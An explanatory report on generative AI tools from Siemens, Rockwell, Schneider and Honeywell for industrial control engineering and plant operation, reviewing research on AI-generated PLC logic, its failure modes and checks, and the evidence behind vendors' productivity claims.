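# Automation vendors and generative AI in industrial control engineering

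## What have the vendors built, and where does it sit in a control system?

An industrial control system is the set of computers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process such as a production line, a refinery or a waterworks. Engineers program these systems in specialised software, and operators run them from screens in a control room or beside the machine. Since 2023 four large suppliers have been adding generative AI to the engineering software, the operator software or both: Siemens of Germany, Schneider Electric of France, and Rockwell Automation and Honeywell of the United States. Generative AI here mostly means language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and write computer code. The industry classes control systems as operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, to distinguish them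 from office IT. A fault in OT can make a pump run dry or a tank overflow.

### From a level sensor to a valve

A simple control system might have a water tank with a level sensor and an inlet valve that is either open or shut. The sensor sends an electric current that rises with the water, by convention from 4 milliamperes when the tank is empty to 20 when it is full. At 16 milliamperes the tank is three-quarters full, since (16 − 4) / (20 − 4) = 0.75. A wire carries the current to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats a short routine. It copies the readings of its sensors into memory, runs its program once from top to bottom, and sends the results to its outputs. Engineers call each pass a scan, and it typically takes a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds.

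The program is the control logic, which determines what the equipment does in response to its sensors. For the tank it might come to four lines, with the level in per cent:

```
IF Level < 40.0 THEN InletValve := TRUE;  END_IF;
IF Level > 80.0 THEN InletValve := FALSE; END_IF;
IF ManualOpen   THEN InletValve := TRUE;  END_IF;
IF Level > 90.0 THEN InletValve := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The valve opens below 40 per cent, shuts above 80, and stays as it was in between. The third line lets an operator open it by hand. The fourth is an interlock, a rule that blocks or stops an action when a condition is unsafe or out of range. Because the PLC sends its outputs only at the end of the scan, the last line to set the valve determines its position. If the last two lines were swapped, an operator who held down the manual button could overfill the tank. Both versions compile, and they behave identically when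 nobody presses the button.

Those lines are in structured text, one of the languages that the international standard IEC 61131-3 defines for PLCs. Siemens calls its version structured control language (SCL). Ladder diagram, from the same standard, draws the rules as rungs of an electrical circuit, a convention inherited from the relay panels that PLCs replaced. Many maintenance electricians read it more easily than text. Function block diagrams join boxes with lines that carry signals, and sequential function charts lay out steps such as fill, heat and drain. A language model produces text, so it can write structured text directly, but it can write a diagram only if there is a way to encode the diagram as text.

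Engineers write and test control logic in an engineering environment, such as Siemens' TIA Portal, then load it into the controller. Operators use a human-machine interface (HMI), the screens that show the tank's level and include the manual button, and never see the code. A chemical works or power station may have thousands of such loops and usually runs them with a distributed control system (DCS), in which many controllers and operator stations across the plant share one set of data. Siemens' SIMATIC PCS 7 and Honeywell's Experion PKS are examples.

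Where an overflow could injure someone, the interlock in the ordinary program is not enough. The plant adds a safety system with its own sensor, controller and means of shutting off the flow, so that a bug in the four lines above cannot disable it. Engineers call this functional safety, meaning the part of a system's safety that depends on its controls acting correctly to prevent physical harm. In process plants, the safety system tends to be physically separate. In factories, the safety program often shares a controller and an engineering environment with the ordinary logic, and certification and access rights keep the two apart. An AI tool that can edit the ordinary logic may therefore be working in the same environment as the safety program.

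### Before loading and after

When a tool is used affects how its mistakes can be caught. A tool in the engineering environment helps to write control logic before anyone loads it into a controller. A reviewer or a simulation may catch its mistakes at that stage. If not, the PLC repeats them on every scan until somebody notices. A tool in the control room works while the plant runs. It normally advises the operator rather than changing the logic, so a person can catch its mistakes, but that person may have only a few minutes and a screen full of alarms. Neither place is obviously safer for a language model, and they need different checks.

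Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider have built mainly for the engineer. Honeywell has built mainly for the operator.

### Tools for engineers

Siemens and Microsoft showed a joint vision for an industrial assistant at the Hannover Messe trade fair in 2023 and announced it as Siemens Industrial Copilot on 31 October that year. In this field, a copilot is an assistant that answers questions and drafts code for a person to accept or reject. Microsoft (2023) promised that Siemens Industrial Copilot would generate, optimise and debug automation code. Siemens would supply the automation and simulation data, and the language models would come from Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

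Two weeks later, Siemens showed the copilot on a real production machine at the stand it shared with Schaeffler, a maker of bearings and motion technology, at the SPS trade fair in Nuremberg. According to Siemens' *AI for industry* (2023), the copilot was connected to TIA Portal through Openness, an interface for outside software, and generated PLC code from plain-language requests. It also drew on manuals and guidelines to help maintenance staff trace faults, so the first demonstration covered operation as well as engineering.

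The product that followed in April 2024 was narrower. Siemens (2024) listed code generation in SCL, explanations of existing SCL blocks, a first draft of the operator screens, and plain-language search of its manuals. Each of these functions responds to a single request. Engineers could import suggested code directly into TIA Portal without copying and pasting.

Siemens (2026) claimed that its Eigen Engineering Agent, launched in April 2026, plans, executes and validates engineering tasks, whereas copilots "merely generate advice". An engineering agent here means a language-model system that carries out several steps and checks its own output before a person reviews it. According to Siemens' *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026), Eigen breaks a request into steps, compares its result with the project's standards and revises it before handing it over. It reads the whole TIA Portal project,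 including function blocks, data types, operator screens and drive settings, so a newcomer can ask for all the blocks that control a particular station.

Siemens' product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, describes a tool that generates and adapts code in SCL and ladder diagram, produces test logic, fixes compile errors and changes properties across many objects at once. It also scripts operator screens, sets drive and motor parameters, and configures PROFINET, the network that links controllers to their devices. Ladder diagram is a notable addition because Siemens had named only SCL in 2024.

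In June, Siemens (2026) extended the agent to earlier stages of a project. Electrical engineers draw a machine's wiring in their own design software, and automation engineers then retype the device lists. Eigen now reads the electrical design files, flags inconsistencies, adds the devices to the TIA Portal project and creates the tags, the names by which code refers to each signal. For the tank, it can take the level sensor from the wiring drawing and produce the variable `Level`. It can also turn a plain-language description of a machine's stations, devices and intended behaviour into a complete project structured according to Siemens' guidelines.

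On 25 November 2026, Siemens (2026) extended Eigen to process plants by launching a version for PCS 7. Process plant projects begin with spreadsheets of thousands of sensors, valves and pumps, each with its own settings and alarm limits, which engineers transfer largely by hand. For each item, Eigen picks a template from the project's library, creates a chart from it, names the chart to fit the plant's scheme and fills in the limits and units. When the engineer uploads a revised spreadsheet, Eigen proposes changes only where the data differ. This is much more constrained than writing logic from a description, because the template already contains the logic.

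The PCS 7 version also explains existing control logic. Siemens says that tracing a single interlock can take hours where documentation is incomplete, and that an engineer can now ask the agent how a temperature signal reaches the shutdown logic. The agent can help create new charts too. It works in the engineering environment, separate from the running plant. The chemical company BASF is among the first to test it.

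It is unclear how much of this still runs on Microsoft's models. The copilot of 2023 and 2024 used Azure OpenAI Service, but Siemens did not name Microsoft or any other model supplier when it announced Eigen in April and its additions in June.

On 30 October 2023, a day before the Siemens announcement, Control Design's *Artificial intelligence enters automation world to design control systems* (2023) reported that Rockwell and Microsoft would add Azure OpenAI Service to FactoryTalk Design Studio, Rockwell's cloud-based engineering environment. Rockwell's manual, *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, describes the resulting copilot. Users with the Basic licence can ask it questions about the help pages and error-code documentation. Users with the Core licence can also give it access to their project. It can then summarise the project, find every use of a component, write programs and routines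 in ladder diagram or structured text, rename tags, assign a program to a controller and undo its last change.

According to the manual, the copilot can explain safety-related code and device settings but cannot modify them. It also works from its own representation of the project, which goes out of date when an engineer edits the project by hand. Unless the engineer then sends an update command, later requests may fail or return wrong answers.

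A cloud service is of little use in a plant that keeps its control network off the internet. In November 2025 Rockwell Automation (2025) announced a small language model meant to run on desktop computers, servers and even HMI panels, including at sites with no outside connection. It is based on the nine-billion-parameter version of Nemotron Nano, an open model from the chip company NVIDIA, which is small enough to run without a data centre. Rockwell fine-tuned it (trained it further) on data from the Design Studio copilot. The company planned to show the model at its own trade fair that month, and the announcement reads more like a preview than a product launch. Running the model on an HMI panel puts an engineering assistant on the same hardware that operators use to run the machine, though this does not by itself make the model part of the control loop.

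Rockwell then connected code generation to simulation in a demonstration for Hannover Messe in April 2026. Rockwell Automation's *AI orchestrated factory engineering at Hannover* (2026) previewed a closed loop between Design Studio and Emulate3D, Rockwell's software for simulating machines and production lines, with models from Azure OpenAI. Controls, Drives & Automation's *AI‑orchestrated system design* (2026) describes the intended workflow, in which an engineer builds and refines a model of the factory in plain language, AI agents turn it into a controller project, and the project is tested on the simulated factory before anyone installs hardware. For the tank, a simulation could show what happens to the level when the manual button is pressed at 90 per cent, if someone had included that case.

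Schneider Electric announced its Industrial Copilot at Hannover Messe in 2025. It exists only as a module of EcoStruxure Automation Expert, an engineering environment that follows a newer standard, IEC 61499, which lets engineers design an application first and distribute it over controllers afterwards. In Automation World's *Inside Schneider Electric's New Industrial Copilot with Aurelien LeSant* (2025), LeSant, Schneider's chief technology officer for industrial automation, said the copilot builds the structure of an application, meaning the pieces of equipment and the sequences between them, from a description of the process. It then generates code, tests and documentation, drawing on existing libraries of function blocks. It also explains old code whose authors have left. LeSant said Microsoft supplies the AI engine and Schneider the "industrial intelligence".

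In the same interview, LeSant said that users had to select tasks by hand, and that Schneider wanted each function to become an agent that the system would call automatically. By April 2026 the company had presented a version of this, which it described as a set of agentic capabilities running on Microsoft's Azure AI (Schneider Electric, 2026). Automation Magazine's *Challenge accepted* describes specialised agents under an orchestrator, a program that assigns each job to a suitable agent. Payne (2026), in *Schneider Electric, Microsoft industrial automation AI*, adds that agents check the logic in simulation before it goes onto physical hardware. H2E Power, a green hydrogen producer, has piloted the system.

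### Honeywell and the control room

In October 2024, Honeywell agreed with Google Cloud to bring Google's Gemini models to Honeywell Forge, its industrial data platform, with the aim of providing AI agents for industrial staff. The products that have since appeared for Honeywell's DCS help operators at their screens rather than write control code.

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant went on sale in March 2026. According to Honeywell (2026), it combines a site's historical data with live readings and uses language models to analyse the site's recorded knowledge, so that it can warn operators of trouble before an alarm sounds. In pilots with companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies, the warnings came five to ten minutes ahead on average. The assistant makes no changes itself, and the operator decides whether to act on a warning.

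Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition on 9 June 2026, describing recommendations, automated decisions and a proof of concept at Borouge International's Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (Control Global, 2026) gives the fullest account. One agent looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted while still giving plausible values. Another uses machine learning to find unusual patterns across the process, and a third applies fixed rules. A small language model converts the plant's written procedures into automated work instructions, or interviews engineers where no procedure exists. The conversion happens in advance, and the plant's experts verify the result before operators can use it, so the model does not improvise a response during an emergency.

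The platform can also act without the operator. In Control Global's example, the system replaces a drifted sensor's reading with a calculated value. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at 60 per cent. The four lines of logic are still correct, but they are using a false number. Once the system substitutes a calculated level, the valve may open or shut, although nobody has edited the code. A tool can therefore change what a plant does without changing its control logic. Experion Cognition does more than advise, although Honeywell lets plants start with guidance and add automation later.

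Honeywell keeps this layer apart from the controllers, on dedicated servers. These normally sit at the level of the plant network that holds site-wide systems, one above the operator stations, and the layer needs no cloud connection. Google's cloud service therefore has no obvious role, and Honeywell's two Experion announcements do not mention Google. The safety system is also separate. In Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026), Honeywell manager Johan School says that Experion has no access to the safety controller by default.

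Honeywell promised Experion Cognition for the third quarter of 2026, but does not appear to have announced its release since. In October it launched two products with similar names, though neither launch shows that Experion Cognition was released on schedule. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) describes the first, Forge Cognition, as agents and simulation for the operators of buildings, campuses and industrial sites. The product uses technology from NVIDIA and Dell and is on trial at an NVIDIA campus. In the headline of Lichtenberg's *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (2026), the company's technology chief says that humans will run it for now. The second, Forge Plant Cognition, followed on 26 October, again with NVIDIA and Dell, according to dpa-AFX's *Honeywell Launches Forge Plant Cognition* (2026).

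Control Global reports that the next major release of Honeywell's Experion PKS, due in the first quarter of 2027, is to include AI guidance for converting piping diagrams and written control descriptions into operator graphics and control strategies. Honeywell would then offer AI for engineering work, as Siemens does with its agent for PCS 7.

| Vendor | Product | Date | User | Place in the system |
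|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Industrial Copilot for TIA Portal | April 2024 | Engineer | Engineering environment, PLC |
| Siemens | Eigen Engineering Agent | April 2026 | Engineer | Engineering environment, PLC |
| Siemens | Eigen for PCS 7 | November 2026 | Engineer | Engineering environment, DCS |
| Rockwell | FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot | Announced October 2023 | Engineer | Engineering environment, PLC |
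| Rockwell | Model based on Nemotron Nano | Announced November 2025 | Engineers, plant staff | On-site computers and HMI panels |
| Rockwell | Design Studio with Emulate3D | Demonstration, April 2026 | Engineer | Engineering environment and simulation |
| Schneider | Industrial Copilot | 2025; several agents from April 2026 | Engineer | Engineering environment |
| Honeywell | Experion Operations Assistant | March 2026 | Operator | Running DCS, advice |
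| Honeywell | Experion Cognition | Announced June 2026 | Operator | Running DCS, advice and some automatic action |

### From drafts to whole tasks

In 2024, engineers could ask Siemens' copilot for a block of SCL, then review it and accept or reject it. By 2026, they could supply a wiring file or a machine description and get back a configured project. Schneider and Rockwell have moved in the same direction, but Rockwell has only demonstrated the full loop with simulation, while Siemens sells its agent. Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* (2026) reports that Siemens now wants to expand from engineering into production.

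The line between a copilot and an agent is less clear than Siemens suggests in its marketing. Rockwell's copilot already edits the project directly, and Rockwell encourages users in its manual to try a series of commands at once. The amount of work that reaches the reviewer in one piece has clearly grown. In four lines of structured text, a competent engineer will probably notice that the interlock comes before the manual button. A generated project may have hundreds of blocks, along with tags, drive settings and a network configuration, and the same two lines could be in the wrong order in any of those blocks.

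## How does a written requirement become control logic, and how well does it work?

The most fully published example comes from ABB, a Swiss competitor of the four vendors. In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) describe a system that turns a written plant description into function block diagrams. They released the code and test cases with the results.

### From plant description to diagram

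The owner of a process plant usually specifies its automation in a control narrative, a prose document of 5 to more than 500 pages. An engineering contractor writes it without any particular control system in mind, and a control engineer then builds the logic by hand. One of ABB's examples is a plant that makes ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser. Two streams, one of them acid, flow into a reactor, and a ratio controller keeps the acid in proportion to the other stream. The narrative allows acid to flow only while the reactor's level is between 20 and 90 per cent of capacity.

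Spec2Control first splits the narrative, because a long one would exceed the amount of text a language model can process at once. Each piece should describe a part of the plant that fits on one diagram. In the prototype, the engineer chooses where to split the narrative, and its existing sections are often suitable pieces. The reactor section has 3,826 characters and mentions 10 tags.

The model then searches for the function blocks the section needs. A function block is a reusable, tested piece of logic with defined inputs and outputs. One block might read a sensor and raise an alarm at set limits, while another adjusts a valve to hold a flow at its target. The model also picks a control strategy, a standard pattern for connecting blocks. About a dozen strategies cover more than 95 per cent of typical cases in process control. For the reactor, the model picks ratio control, which needs one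 ratio block and two flow controllers.

Generation proceeds through a chain of smaller prompts. The model creates and names the blocks, connects them according to the strategy, and fills in settings such as target values. Separate prompts then add the interlocks and the alarms, and a final one checks that the result is complete. For the reactor, the level sensor's block gets a low alarm at 20 and a high alarm at 90, and either alarm must stop the acid. In structured text, the interlock would be a single line:

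```
StopAcid := LevelLow OR LevelHigh;
```

The model writes all this in a compact text notation that lists blocks, connections and settings. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, converts the notation into a diagram, positions the boxes and lines, and saves the file in the engineering environment's format. An engineer reviews, corrects and tests the diagram in that environment before loading it into a controller. The reactor diagram has 11 function blocks and 32 connections.

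This method limits the mistakes the model can make. The model cannot write a faulty flow controller, because the controller comes from the library, but it can still choose the wrong block, number or connection.

### One wrong number, one missing line

If the model sets the high alarm to 99 instead of 90, acid flows until the reactor is almost full, leaving little room for the acid that still enters while the valve closes. If the model sets it to 9, at least one of the two alarms is on at every level, so the acid never flows, and operators would notice on the first day.

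A missing connection is harder to spot. If nothing links the alarms to the ratio controller, the sensor still works, both thresholds match the narrative, and the alarms still appear on the operator's screen, but the acid keeps flowing. Writing `AND` instead of `OR` has the same effect, since the level can never be below 20 and above 90 at once. All of these versions compile, and with a missing connection or an `AND`, the plant runs normally as long as the level stays between 20 and 90.

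At start-up, the empty reactor is below 20 per cent, so the other stream has to fill it first. If the low alarm stopped both streams, the level could never rise. An engineer who knows how the plant starts would avoid stopping both, but the rule refers only to the acid.

### What ABB measured

ABB could not publish its customers' narratives, so Koziolek and colleagues used a language model to generate 10 new ones from textbook passages and piping diagrams. The new narratives covered refining, desalination, steelmaking and other processes in 65 sections, and experienced control engineers checked them. The researchers compared the output of OpenAI's GPT-5 with an expert-reviewed reference diagram for each section.

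GPT-5 identified the control strategy correctly in every section. It made 98.6 per cent of the strategy's connections correctly and set 168 of 173 alarm parameters (97.1 per cent) correctly. For the other five, it either invented a value or missed one that the narrative gave. The model cost about $0.63 per section.

These are good results, but they cover only part of each diagram. The connection score counts connections that belong to the control strategy, typically two to five per section, while whole diagrams had up to 68. It excludes glue logic, which is the ANDs, ORs, timers and arithmetic between the main blocks. Koziolek and colleagues omitted it because there are many valid ways to write it, so a mismatch with the reference would be weak evidence of an error. Interlocks, however, consist largely of glue logic. In the reactor example, an alarm set to 99 would lower the score, but an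 `AND` in place of the `OR` would not.

The test library also made it hard to implement permissive ranges, such as the reactor's 20 to 90 per cent. Koziolek and colleagues report that the model sometimes made up its own logic for such safety features and sometimes left them out, so the evidence is weakest for the part of the diagram that stops the acid.

The narratives were probably easier than real customers' documents, which can be incomplete or inconsistent and which contractors write in local languages. ABB also tried Spec2Control on commercial projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt works. Koziolek and colleagues report the same quality on these projects for sections with a single strategy and no sequence of steps, but give no figures. The system still cannot handle start-up and shutdown sequences, and the researchers did not run the generated diagrams against a simulated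 plant.

### The labour saving

Koziolek and colleagues estimate that Spec2Control saves 94 to 96 per cent of the labour, but they did not time engineers working with and without it. They first estimated review time by allotting an average time to each diagram element, such as one minute per connection, which gave a median of 42.8 minutes per section. They then assumed that building a diagram by hand takes two to three times as long as reviewing it. For Spec2Control, they allowed five minutes to correct obvious errors. They left review out of the comparison because both methods need it.

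| Minutes per section | Spec2Control | By hand, at 2 × review | By hand, at 3 × review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and correcting | 5 | 85.6 | 128.4 |
| Review | 42.8 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Total | 47.8 | 128.4 | 171.2 |
| Saving without review | | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| Saving with review | | 62.8% | 72.1% |

The time saved is about 81 to 123 minutes per section whether or not review is counted. Leaving review out greatly raises the percentage saved, because review makes up most of the work that remains. A plant that budgeted for a 95 per cent cut in engineering hours would have far too few reviewers.

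Even the saving of 63 to 72 per cent depends mainly on how much longer hand-building is assumed to take than review. If it takes twice as long, the saving cannot exceed 67 per cent, however good the generator is. The calculation also assumes that generated logic takes no longer to review than a colleague's, although with generated logic the reviewer has no colleague to ask why a connection is there.

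### Code that compiles and fails

A compiler checks grammar, data types and names. It can show that a controller can run a program, but not whether the program makes the plant do what it should. Several tests from 2026 therefore ran the generated programs and compared their behaviour with a requirement.

In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the appliance maker Midea and its robotics subsidiary KUKA turned ABB's 65 sections into structured text tasks. They compared each generated program's outputs with those of a hidden reference program. Their own system, which reviews, compiles, runs and repairs its code, averaged 52.2 out of 100 across seven models and scored 65.4 with GPT-5.5. The best of three earlier methods averaged 31.4.

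These scores do not contradict ABB's 98.6 per cent. Tu and colleagues did not test Spec2Control, and their models wrote text instead of connecting blocks in a diagram. Outputs also had to match exactly, and a program that did not build scored zero. But they scored what the running program did, apart from its alarm signals, so mistakes in the glue logic that ABB left out of its figure could lower the score.

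In one case, a refinery controller had to use a target of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor failed, with the sensor fault taking priority. SemaPLC's first version compiled but used 2,500 in both situations. The system found the error only when it forced a low-flow signal and read the output, and then it corrected the code.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of eight models on 301 tasks, which compared every output with that of a reference program after every scan. Across four methods of generation, 84 per cent of programs compiled and 72 per cent behaved correctly throughout. When models wrote the code in one attempt, they succeeded on 87 per cent of tasks whose reference program had 20 lines or fewer, but on only 49 per cent of those with more than 80 lines.

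The most common errors involved output updates, arithmetic and limits, and timing. In one program, a motion sensor switched on a light through a timer. The program ran the timer before giving it the sensor's current reading, so the light came on one scan late. As with the swapped lines in the water tank example, each statement was valid but the order was wrong.

A correct sequence of commands can still fail if the equipment is slow. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to simulated machines. In one example, the program told a gripper to close, waited a fixed time and then raised the lift. When the gripper took longer than that, but still within its specified range, the lift rose without the workpiece. The program should have waited for a signal that the gripper was holding something.

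GPT-5.5 completed 84 per cent of the easy cases, which involved a single function, but only 24.5 per cent of the hard ones, in which separate jobs shared equipment. Of the hard motion-control cases that ran, 65 per cent broke a safety rule. Kim and colleagues gave the model one attempt per program with no tools or feedback, so an engineer working with an agent might do better. However, four methods that were more elaborate and had built-in checks did not consistently improve the results. The simulated machines have also not been validated against physical ones.

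### Local models and knowledge of the plant

Many manufacturers will not send control code to a cloud service. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, 2025) describes an assistant for Mitsubishi Electric controllers that can run on an engineer's own computer. The team, from Mitsubishi Electric and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, fine-tuned a small open model and had it look up relevant passages in the manuals. On 100 requests, 86 per cent of its programs compiled, compared with 87 per cent for GPT-5 with the same look-up. Without fine-tuning, 25 per cent of the local model's programs compiled.

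That comparison covers only compilation. Chen and colleagues also tested whether code from a local model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, behaved correctly. In one attempt, it was correct on 70 per cent of tasks, against 84 per cent for GPT-5.5. When each model wrote five candidates, repaired compiler errors and used its own tests to choose among them, Qwen3.6 reached 83 per cent and GPT-5.5 reached 87 per cent. A local model can therefore come close to a cloud model on short tasks if it gets several attempts.

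Fraunhofer's next system, described in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026), gave the model the signal list, device names, hardware layout and existing programs of a demonstration machine that sorts metal discs. When an engineer asked for blue discs, the assistant replied that the machine had only chrome, red and black ones. The signal list alone was not enough, so the researchers also had to explain where the magazines stood and which way the belt moved.

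Kersting and Benndorf's assistant has four levels of access: advice, code generation, compilation and loading into the controller. The engineer has to trigger compilation and loading explicitly. Kersting and Benndorf have demonstrated the assistant on one machine but have not yet measured whether knowledge of the plant reduces errors.

### What each check can catch

Simulation is the most direct way to find the errors in the reactor example. A tester raises the simulated level to 91 per cent and checks whether the acid stops, which exposes both the missing connection and the wrong `AND`. Mező and Jacsó (2026), in *Recent Advances in PLC Programming Using Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, distinguish software-in-the-loop from hardware-in-the-loop testing. Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses a real controller, so it can also reveal faults in timing and signals. With one model,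 Tu and colleagues raised their score from 43.7 to 54.1 by adding checks on the running program to compilation and a review of the specification.

A simulation covers only the situations someone runs, and the faults it reveals depend on when the tester checks the outputs. Chen and colleagues found that comparing outputs only at the end of each run missed 98 of 157 faulty programs, because the outputs had returned to their correct values by then. An interlock that fails for a few scans could easily pass such a test.

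Language models can also write the tests, which saves time but adds another source of error. In a small trial by Chen and colleagues, a program known to be correct passed only 75 of 138 working test suites. The others contained at least one wrong expected result. Those 75 suites caught 73 per cent of deliberately planted errors. Such tests are useful for choosing between candidate programs, but passing them is weak evidence that a program is correct.

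In formal checking, an engineer states a property, such as "whenever the level is above 90 per cent, the acid valve is shut", and a tool analyses a mathematical model of the program to establish whether any sequence of inputs can violate it. This can find rare combinations of inputs that no tester would think to try. However, the tool checks only the properties someone has stated, and current tools have trouble with some common features of control logic. In Tu and colleagues' set-up, the checker neither proved nor disproved any of 174 properties in 32 programs that used a standard timer.

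A formal check can also confirm a misunderstanding. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, a system generated both a program and the properties to check it against. Both required the machine to hold the workpiece until a receiver confirmed having it, but the receiver could not confirm until the machine let go. The program passed its check, and the machine waited forever. Tests and properties are much more useful when someone who has read the requirement independently writes them.

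Sequence charts raise a similar problem. In *LLM4SFC*, a Bosch project, Glick, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025) blocked the model from producing invalid notation as it wrote, and 75 to 94 per cent of attempts gave valid charts. The language standard still allows a valid chart to jump out of one parallel branch while another is running, so finding such jumps requires a separate analysis.

### Which steps the vendors use

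Of the four vendors' tools, Siemens' agent for PCS 7 is closest to ABB's method because it fills in ready-made templates. Kersting and Benndorf list Siemens' earlier copilot as covering code generation, compilation and loading. Schneider and Rockwell link generation to simulation, though Rockwell has so far done so only in a demonstration. Honeywell plans to start from written control descriptions, as Spec2Control does.

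The vendors' announcements do not make clear how these tools split a long specification, whether they handle interlocks in a separate step, or whether any of them uses formal checking. Kersting and Benndorf note that commercial copilots lack controlled evaluation datasets. Buyers therefore cannot compare the products' error rates with ABB's results or those of the academic tests.

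## What productivity do the vendors claim, and what stands behind the figures?

Siemens, Schneider and Honeywell have given figures for what their tools achieve, but Rockwell does not appear to have published any. When it previewed code generation linked to simulation, Rockwell Automation (2026) said only that the method "dramatically shortens engineering and commissioning cycles". Bacidore, in *Let generative AI be your design Copilot*, describes the copilot's presentation at Rockwell's trade fair in late 2024 and lists its functions but gives no figure for time saved.

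| Date | Company | Claim | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Siemens and Microsoft | Will "reduce a task that previously took weeks to minutes" | None |
| August 2025 | Schneider, in Automation World | Cuts development time "between 30-50%" | None |
| March 2026 | Honeywell | Predictions "an average of 5-10 minutes before alarm incidents" | Pilots, including Chevron and TotalEnergies |
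| April 2026 | Siemens | "two to five times faster execution than manual workflows"; "up to 80 percent higher overall solution quality"; up to 50 per cent greater efficiency | Pilots with more than 100 companies in 19 countries |
| November 2026 | Siemens | "time-saving potential of around 20 percent to 60 percent for specific tasks" | "Initial estimates" for selected uses |

Every figure for the engineering tools comes from the company that sells the product. Neither Siemens nor Schneider says how many projects it timed, or whether it counted the hours engineers spent on review and commissioning (getting the system working on site). Including review time lowers the saving that ABB's researchers estimated for Spec2Control from about 95 per cent to between 63 and 72 per cent.

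### From weeks to minutes, then two to five times

It is unclear whether the 2023 claim was about coding or simulation. Microsoft wrote that the copilot would generate, optimise and debug code and shorten simulation times, and that "this" would cut a task from weeks to minutes, but neither company named the task. The claim was also a forecast, made months before the product went on sale.

Siemens' later figures are far more modest. A speedup of two to five times would cut two 40-hour weeks to between 16 and 40 hours. The later claim closest to the 2023 one is in *Record Third Quarter* (Busch and Bienert, 2026), where Siemens' chief executive and finance chief said that the agent imports a machine's electrical design in minutes, while engineers needed days to enter the data by hand. That is believable because the task is mostly retyping, but it is a small part of building a control system.

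Siemens's April 2026 figures are hard to reconcile with each other. At two to five times the speed, a task that used to take an hour would take 12 to 30 minutes. If 50 per cent greater efficiency means 50 per cent more work per hour, the same task would take 40 minutes. Perhaps the first figure covers only the agent's part of the job and the second also includes the engineer's, but Siemens does not say so.

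"Up to" makes the claim vaguer still, because it would be true even if one pilot reached 50 per cent and all the others saved nothing. A buyer needs the median and the spread, including any projects that took longer with the agent. Siemens nonetheless presents the figures as "measurable results" in *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*.

The quality claim is the weakest of the set because Siemens does not define "solution quality". It could mean fewer faults, closer adherence to naming rules or higher marks from a reviewer. An 80 per cent improvement could be a score that rises from 5 to 9 out of 10 or a pass rate that rises from 20 tasks in 100 to 36, and an engineer would treat those two tools very differently. It is also unclear whether the 80 per cent is relative to manual work or to off-the-shelf AI tools, because Siemens contrasts the agent with both in its companion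 announcement.

Siemens was more careful in November. It called the figures for process plants estimates, gave 20 per cent as the low end, and said that actual savings depend on the project's complexity, scope and standardisation, and on how well the engineers already know PCS 7. It still does not say which tasks save 20 per cent and which save 60.

Schneider's figure has less support. LeSant, its technology chief, gave a range of 30 to 50 per cent in an interview and attributed it to several of the copilot's functions combined. He named no baseline or customer. Automation World shortened the range to "up to 50%" in its introduction.

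### Warnings before an alarm

Honeywell's figure instead measures how early its assistant warns an operator. In Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025), Frederic Robert, a senior engineer at the customer, TotalEnergies, describes the pilot at the company's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The unit involved heats heavy oil residues until they break down into lighter products and coke. Dips in steam pressure could stop its compressor and shut the unit down.

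The assistant warned of five such dips an average of 12 minutes ahead, against a target of 10 to 15 minutes. Operators used the time to switch off less important steam users and keep the compressor running. Another function correctly predicted when operators would have to clear coke from the heating coils, but the pilot included only one such event. Robert spoke at Honeywell's own user conference, and Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* calls the results preliminary. Even so, this is the most specific customer result any of the four vendors can cite, since it includes the plant, the event, the count and the target.

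Honeywell's range of warning times still does not show that the assistant predicts well. A clock that rang every 15 minutes, whatever the plant was doing, would also "warn" of every alarm. Each alarm would come between 0 and 15 minutes after the last ring, so the average warning would be 7.5 minutes, which is in the middle of Honeywell's range.

The assistant's rate of false alarms, or warnings with no incident after them, distinguishes it from the clock. If it gave 50 warnings and 5 were real, operators would have reduced steam use 45 times for nothing, or would have learned to ignore it. The rate of missed alarms matters just as much. The average warning time includes only the events that the assistant warned of, so it would still be 12 minutes if another 15 dips had come without warning. Neither Honeywell nor Robert gives either rate.

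False alarms can also be hard to count, because when an operator acts on a warning and nothing happens, the action may have prevented an incident or there may have been no incident to prevent. A plant can avoid this problem by running the system for a few months without showing operators its warnings, then comparing its predictions with what happened. Robert also wanted 15 to 25 minutes' notice of steam losses, which suggests that 12 minutes is useful but tight.

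### What other customers report

Siemens names more customers than its competitors, but they mostly offer endorsements. In 2023 Schaeffler's chief executive predicted that the copilot, the subject of a joint pilot, would help staff work more efficiently. BASF is testing the agent for PCS 7, but its statement in Siemens' announcement is about the potential of industrial AI in general. ANDRITZ Metals, an Austrian supplier of metal-processing plants, uses the agent for code, documentation and fault-finding. Its head of engineering processes expects "massive gains" from AI but reports none so far.

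According to *Siemens Expands Generative AI-Powered Industrial Copilot*, the machine builder thyssenkrupp Automation Engineering used the earlier copilot on a machine that inspects electric car batteries and planned to use it at its sites worldwide from 2025. This is evidence of serious interest, but it includes no measurement.

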